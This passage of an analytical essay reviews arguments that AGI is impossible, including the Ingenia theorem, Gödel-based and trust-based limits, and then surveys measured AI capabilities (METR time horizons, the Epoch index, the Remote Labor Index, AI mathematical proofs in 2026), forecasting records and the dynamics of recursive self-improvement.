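### Whether human-level AI needs a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith's case therefore depends on the assumption that a machine must copy the brain to match it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), a review of their book by William Rapaport, an AI researcher at Smith's university, examines this assumption by distinguishing simulation from emulation. A machine simulates a behaviour by giving the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever its method, and emulates it by following the same procedure, perhaps in every detail. Landgrebe and Smith argue that emulating the brain is impossible,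 but most AI researchers are not trying to do it.

Human-level AI does not require exact simulation. There is no standard human brain to reproduce, and people differ greatly in what they can do. Rapaport repeats a colleague's observation that an AI system only has to perform somewhere within the human range.

Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith say that such cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, which nobody can provide for a complex system. Human drivers aren't that reliable either. Self-driving cars might cause new kinds of accident, but Rapaport thinks the important question is whether there are fewer serious accidents in total. In the same way, a machine might hold a useful conversation with only a partial model of how conversation works, and without being able to predict what the other person will say.

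Rapaport also objects that the book does not prove AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith survey the known types of mathematical model and find that none fits complex systems, but he says they do not show that no other type could exist. One of their own main sources on complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

In the second edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith add that much human skill is unconscious and that nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. This is a problem for a model that learns only from text, since people rarely write down how they keep their balance. It is less of a problem for reinforcement learning, which does not need a record of how people perform a skill.

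### The Ingenia theorem

Neural networks can represent an enormous range of behaviour. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a large enough network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that training may not find suitable weights even when they exist.

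*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) contains an attempted proof that no one can find a program with human-like behaviour in a realistic time by learning from data. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation and that such a program exists.

Their argument uses computational complexity theory. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that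 the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

An NP-hard problem can still have many easy cases. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of only three artificial neurons, each with two possible outputs. They proved that deciding whether any weights will make it classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this is a worst-case result, so no fast method works for every set of examples unless all of NP is easy. The examples people actually use may still be easy, and developers routinely train much larger networks.

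Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can draw as many perfect examples as she likes from a distribution D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her program may be no longer than a limit K, which stands for the available computer memory. She succeeds if she has a non-negligible chance of finding a program A such that:

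Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

In this formula, s is a situation described by n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like. If 5 of 100 possible replies are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin by which it must beat guessing, ε(n), can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

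The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a source of examples, each a string of binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. They are promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and they have to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions, even though the two cases are so different.

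Suppose, then, that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
3. If that program does clearly better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

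All the other steps are fast, so a fast learning method would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable as well. They call this the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude from it that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are at best "decoys" that seem human only because nobody has tested them hard enough. They also argue that building separate parts, such as language and vision, and then joining them cannot help, because if that worked, it would be a fast way to solve a problem they say is intractable.

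### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the artificial examples of Perfect-vs-Chance. Having such a method would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the contradiction does not follow.

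The proof holds for a method that must learn every such distribution, but computer scientists have long accepted that no tractable method can learn everything a computer can compute quickly.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. The same conclusion would follow even for learning to sort images by whether their average brightness exceeds a fixed value.

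Human behaviour also has structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what they see has the regular structure of natural images. Learning methods can exploit such structure through an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. No bias helps with every possible problem, but the right one can make a particular problem much easier. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because their layout suits natural images. Guerzhoy admits that researchers may never find a good enough bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that none exists.

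Someone might try to defend the theorem by finding human behaviour that no method can learn. With enough paper, a person can follow almost any set of instructions, including instructions for encrypting a message so that nobody can predict the result. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the person's intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. If the data left out a secret key that the person used, no learner could predict the encrypted message, but neither could another person, so we would learn little about intelligence from the failure.

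Van Rooij and colleagues set a very low standard for success, which makes the theorem look stronger, and then say that present AI systems fail to meet it. But language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. For the same reason, though, the theorem cannot show that any particular system fails in the situations people actually meet.

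Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), he adds an argument based on human origins. If no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either the usual assumption about NP is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumption, although people would exist only where the unlikely event had happened. A simpler explanation is that producing human-level language was never intractable.

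Van Rooij and colleagues meant their proof to support their objection to companies that describe AGI as inevitable. They are right to object, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued from this that human minds are not computers. They reasoned that a computer that proves theorems amounts to a formal system, so there is a true statement it cannot prove, but a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. The standard reply, which Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) traces back to Turing,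 is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent. People do not know that their own reasoning is consistent, and they often contradict themselves. If a mathematician's mind were a formal system, the mathematician might be no more able than the computer to establish the true statement that their own system cannot prove.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument might not apply to every machine. Penrose thinks the human mind may use a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce, and people might one day build a device that uses the same process.

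The limit set by Gödel's theorem is also far beyond what people have achieved. In SciLogs' *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora observes that people have proved only a small part of all possible mathematics. An AI mathematician that could prove everything people have proved and more would be superhuman, even if it left infinitely many truths unproved.

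### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's method to prove something narrower than Lucas and Penrose claimed. They consider AI systems that can either answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

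They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest case concerns a system, A, that has to decide whether computer programs always stop or may run for ever. It assumes that A itself always stops and always gives the same output for the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that does the following:

1. Run A on the code of G.
2. If A outputs "always stops", run for ever.
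3. Otherwise, stop at once.

If A outputs that G always stops, G runs forever and A is wrong. So an accurate A never gives that output, and G stops. Anyone who trusts that A is accurate can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give the correct answer. The developers could improve A to handle G, but someone could then use the improved version to write a new program that it can't handle. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that give random outputs, and to problems such as planning a series of moves.

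Panigrahy and Sharan find the same problem in systems that estimate the probability that a program will stop, where the estimate must be within 0.25 of the true probability. For any such system that always finishes running, they can construct a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. In another version, the system could work out the answer only by running for almost as long as the program itself, while a person can settle the matter with a short proof.

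The theorem does not rule out human-level AI in the ordinary sense. It does not apply to systems that sometimes make mistakes, which include people and present AI systems, or to accurate systems that nobody trusts. Even a system that was both accurate and trusted could solve an enormous number of useful problems, as Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge, and it might be better than every person at nearly all of them. No individual person would meet their definition of human-level reasoning, because a single failure on a problem that at least one person can solve disqualifies a system.

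The same construction works on people. Suppose that Anna never says anything false, and consider the sentence "Anna will never say that this sentence is true." Saying that it is true would make it false, so she can't say it. Her friends, who trust her, can see that the sentence is true and say so, but nobody would conclude that Anna was less intelligent than they are. A second AI system that assumed that A was accurate could prove that G stops, just as people can.

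The result matters more for guarantees about safety. Panigrahy and Sharan apply it to checking whether a program will ever enter a harmful state. They show that, under some conditions on the checker's behavior, an accurate and trusted checker must fail to decide some cases that people can decide. Majumdar uses related theorems to argue that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it counts as an AGI. These results restrict what anyone can certify in every case without limiting how capable a system can be.

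### What each argument would rule out

| Argument | What it would rule out, if sound | Whether it would rule out people too |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas and Penrose) | Human-level AI on any computer | No, provided people can know that their own reasoning is consistent |
| Missing models (Landgrebe and Smith) | Human-level AI on any computer, if it has to copy the brain | No, because a brain does not need a model of itself |
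| Changing data (Landgrebe and Smith) | Any learner that needs the future to resemble its training data | Yes, because people also learn from the past |
| Ingenia theorem (van Rooij and colleagues) | A fast method that can learn every distribution | Yes, because people cannot learn every distribution either |
| Accuracy and trust (Panigrahy and Sharan) | A system with all three properties at once | Yes, for a person who never made a mistake and whom others trusted |

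Only the arguments from Gödel's theorem and from missing models would rule out human-level intelligence in computers but not in people. The first requires that people can know their own reasoning is consistent, and the second requires that a machine must copy the brain to match it. Nobody has established either premise. The Ingenia theorem and Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem come with proofs, but the proven results are compatible with human-level AI.

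The concern about changing data is still reasonable as a claim about present methods. Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments, including some that seem to be about what computers can do in principle, depend on whether a language model can learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Nobody has proved that it can or that it can't, so the best evidence comes from training such models and testing them on problems that differ from their training data.

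## What AI systems have been measured to do

The best-known tests of what AI systems can do come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours. The method has four steps:

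1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task.
2. Each model attempts every task about eight times, working as an agent with tools. A program scores the attempts, and the researchers count each one as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that gives the chance of success at any task length.
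4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the factor is five, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks.

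A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

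The people METR times are also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A "two-hour" task may therefore take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

Horizons also vary greatly between fields. In January 2026 METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, partly because the models' vision was poor. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models have become better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test and took roughly 40 minutes per task.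 Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

### The trend and one extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Across the models in between, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives shorter doubling times for recent models: 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

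METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks AI systems can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

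If growth continues at a steady rate, the time until a model reaches a longer horizon is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

A working week is about 40 hours and a working month about 167. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon would take log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.06 doublings, or about 7.4 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table measures time from GPT-6 Astra's release and also shows the slower, long-run rate.

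| Horizon at 50% reliability | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates assume that growth stays exponential, that 40 hours is about right for today's best models, and that tasks much longer than the present ones get harder for AI in the same way. They apply only to well-specified software and research tasks that a program can score, and the model would still fail half the time.

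An error in the starting point would matter less than a change in the rate. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people's speeds moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, that would shift the dates by about four months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an untested source of bias that could change the doubling time.

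The longest tasks are also the least well measured. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, so the other lengths were estimates. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite, because finding a model's limit requires enough tasks that the model fails. The November tasks help with this, but their lengths are also estimates.

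*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that equal proportional increases in time horizon do not always mean equal progress. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the present pattern. The extrapolation to a working year depends on that assumption.

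### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included work that a program cannot easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

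METR rates the test designs of newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the best designs were "clearly below the bar". The best models therefore seem close to an acceptable standard but don't clearly meet it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends for work like this to remain hard to establish.

This weakness is to be expected from reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring attempts. No program can score the choice of a new research direction the way it can score code, and people may need years to learn whether the choice was good. Both METR tasks bear on whether AI can take over AI research, because researchers have to design informative experiments and recognise weak arguments.

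### Three broader measures

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D, and it finds the values that best fit all the scores together:

score of m on b = σ(slope of b × (C of m − D of b))

Epoch's method can compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method covers fewer kinds of task than Epoch's but gives its results in units of hours.

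Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, and Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra in September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a gain of five points in two months is about twice the usual pace. But two months is a short period, and any faults the benchmarks share also affect the index.

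*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

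In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects it was tested on to a standard that human judges accepted. Anthropic's results, published in November 2026, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. This is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond work that a program can score, because people judge the results and the projects come from a real market. The agents still fail on most projects, and a freelance project with a written brief is easier to hand over than most of what an employee does.

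ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new by giving it unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, notes that OpenAI got this result with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison played under less favourable conditions. Products such as ChatGPT normally preserve the reasoning too, so the score may fairly reflect what the model can do, but the comparison exaggerates its lead over older models.

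The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. The warning seems right, because the same model fails nearly four fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 AI systems solved three of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns this function:

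ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. If it is true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. A standard estimate of the number of primes below x would then be off by at most a constant times √x × log x.

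On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a remark quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein then confirmed it with his own checks, which also covered a 76,000-line version.

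OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts flowing smoothly in three dimensions must keep doing so, or whether the equations can break down, for example by giving an infinite speed.

The third problem is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that every four-dimensional shape that can be stretched into the sphere without tearing can also be stretched into it without tearing or creating kinks. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing shapes that can be stretched into the sphere without tearing, but not without creating kinks. According to GeekRadar's report on the papers, the main result has a proof in Lean.

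A model cannot have seen the answer to an open problem before solving it, so prior exposure to the answer, a common explanation for high test scores, cannot explain a correct solution. The models certainly learned from published mathematics, and some of the ideas they combined may have come from it, but human mathematicians learn from it too.

A proof in Lean also removes the risk that an expert will accept a convincing argument with a gap, because a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, but this is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

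These results settle one part of the debate, since AI can now make major mathematical discoveries that people had sought for decades. They are weaker evidence about work where people must also choose the problem or where computers cannot check the answer.

### What test scores can hide

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust many benchmark results. One is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers end up in the training data, so a model can score well from memory. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, has 500 problems from public software projects, and the original solutions are also public. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026 and found that 59.4% were flawed, mostly because the tests rejected solutions that worked. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions.

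OpenAI had chosen problems on which a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. Small differences between high scores are almost meaningless, because bad tests make a capable model look worse and leaked solutions make a weak one look better.

The audit also weakens one check on the time-horizon trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, faster than on their own tasks. Their main result does not depend on this check.

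Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the test's answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had few tasks in some length ranges, and that most of the task descriptions are public. Many of the tasks of about two to four hours came from cybersecurity contests, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. The essay does not show that anyone has done this. The possibility is a reason to distrust small differences between two companies' models, but it can hardly explain a trend that runs through many companies' models over seven years and continued after the tasks changed.

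A more serious objection concerns work that can't be checked automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program could score all of METR's original tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that benchmark tasks are usually well defined and self-contained, while much human work is neither. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this objection. Models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

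OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's staff use AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a model after training).

Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the well-known charts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of about 27 hours if METR's trend had carried over to real work. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

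The comparison has weaknesses. Naam derived the 27-hour figure by converting Epoch index scores into time horizons; METR did not measure it. The gap is also much smaller at 50% reliability, because agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours. The agents therefore seem to manage many long tasks and fail at many short ones, perhaps because the short ones need access or background knowledge that the agents lack. Naam's essay also discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. Still, an employer who needs reliable work will care about the 80% horizon, which is only 12 minutes.

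Epoch reached a similar result when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

The objection about checkable work therefore weakens the case for inferring directly from time horizons or the Epoch index that AI can do most jobs. It applies little to the mathematical results, which people value for their own sake. It applies partly to the Remote Labor Index, because people judge the work but the briefs are fairly clear.

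### Forecasts compared with outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts in the same study put it at 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. One miss would not prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but the same forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do on several other benchmarks.

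Surveys of AI researchers show a similar pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The previous year's survey had put that date at 2060. The researchers also expected it to take more than two decades before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, but AI solved a problem of this kind three years later.

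An expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a report the association published in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Events have not yet proved them right or wrong. Their prediction had no date, and it is unclear how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach". When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. That may be true under a loose definition, but the model falls short of people at judging arguments, so it does not meet the strictest definitions.

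Some forecasts have been too optimistic about AI's ability to do ordinary work. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. By Naam's calculation, the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times longer than those on OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks. The project has nonetheless moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

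Simon's generation overestimated how quickly AI would progress, while most recent forecasters underestimated its progress in mathematics and on benchmarks. These recent underestimates are a reason to take short timelines seriously. But nobody has a comparably long record of forecasts about everyday work, where the measurements are newer and AI's results are much weaker.

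## Whether AI can go beyond human level, and how fast

If AI reaches human level, it could stay near that level for decades or go far past it within months. People who expect a rapid rise mostly rely on Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this idea, quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

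"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine can be better than people at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in more of the steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

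1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers meant "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, a much slower timetable than most 2026 forecasts. He supported the step to AI with arguments from evolution and from copying the brain.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Training neural networks has been extendible so far, since developers have repeatedly built better models by using more computation, more data and better algorithms. The step to AI+ therefore seems fairly likely to hold if the first human-level AI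 comes from training a neural network.

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers assumed that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, capability after 25 generations is almost 11 times its starting level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

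Chalmers allowed for several obstacles. Intelligence may not be able to rise far above the human level, or the gains may shrink, as in the example. Skill at designing AI may grow without improving other abilities. Systems that could build better successors may also never do so, because they lack the resources or motivation, or because a disaster or people prevent it. His conclusion holds only if no such obstacle arises.

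### Why human ability is not a physical limit

Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and evolution shaped them for survival and reproduction, so they are very unlikely to be as intelligent as a physical system can be. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several advantages of machines. Signals travel at about 120 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres and more than a million times faster in optical fibre. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles a second.

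A brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once, so these ratios don't mean that a machine would think a million times faster. METR finds that agents are typically only several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Faster signals matter more for how large a machine can be. Signals would take longer to cross a brain much larger than ours, but a computer can fill a building and still pass them quickly.

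Machines also have better memory in some respects. People can keep only a few items in mind at a time, while a computer can store whole libraries exactly. Each person has to learn a skill separately, but developers can copy a trained model's weights to as many machines as they can afford.

The earlier estimate of training compute gives a sense of how many copies that might be. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the computation used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could generate about 30 trillion. If a person thinks at ten tokens a second, which is only a guess, a 2,000-hour working year is 72 million tokens. The computation used in one training run could then supply more than 400,000 worker-years. The true figure could be far lower, since a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work.

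*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the leading labs' effective workforces to grow in this way from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems running around the clock. Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast in *From AGI to Superintelligence* was more extreme. He imagined a lab going from a few hundred researchers to over 100,000 times as many, all working at ten or more times human speed.

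Many copies of a mind are not the same as a better mind. A million average chess players who could only vote on each move might still lose to the world champion. But machines have also surpassed the best human players at chess and Go. A model that only imitated human writing might stop near human level, whereas reinforcement learning also rewards solutions that no person has found.

### A loop with two inputs

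The physical case shows that intelligence above human level is possible, but not how quickly AI could reach it. The speed depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

AI research needs labour, from people or AI systems, and computing power to run experiments. Economists often combine two such inputs like this:

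research output = labourᵃ × experimental compute¹⁻ᵃ

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If labour and computing power matter equally, a is ½, and Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold increase in labour raises research output only about 316-fold. If a is ¼, output rises about 18-fold. Both increases are still enormous, but if a lab's number of chips is fixed, its research output grows much less than its number of researchers.

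Research also gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes a standard equation from the economics of growth and applies it to A, the efficiency of AI algorithms:

rate of improvement in A = k × Lᵞ × A¹⁻ᵝ

L is research labour, k is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent γ (λ in the original) is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experiments.

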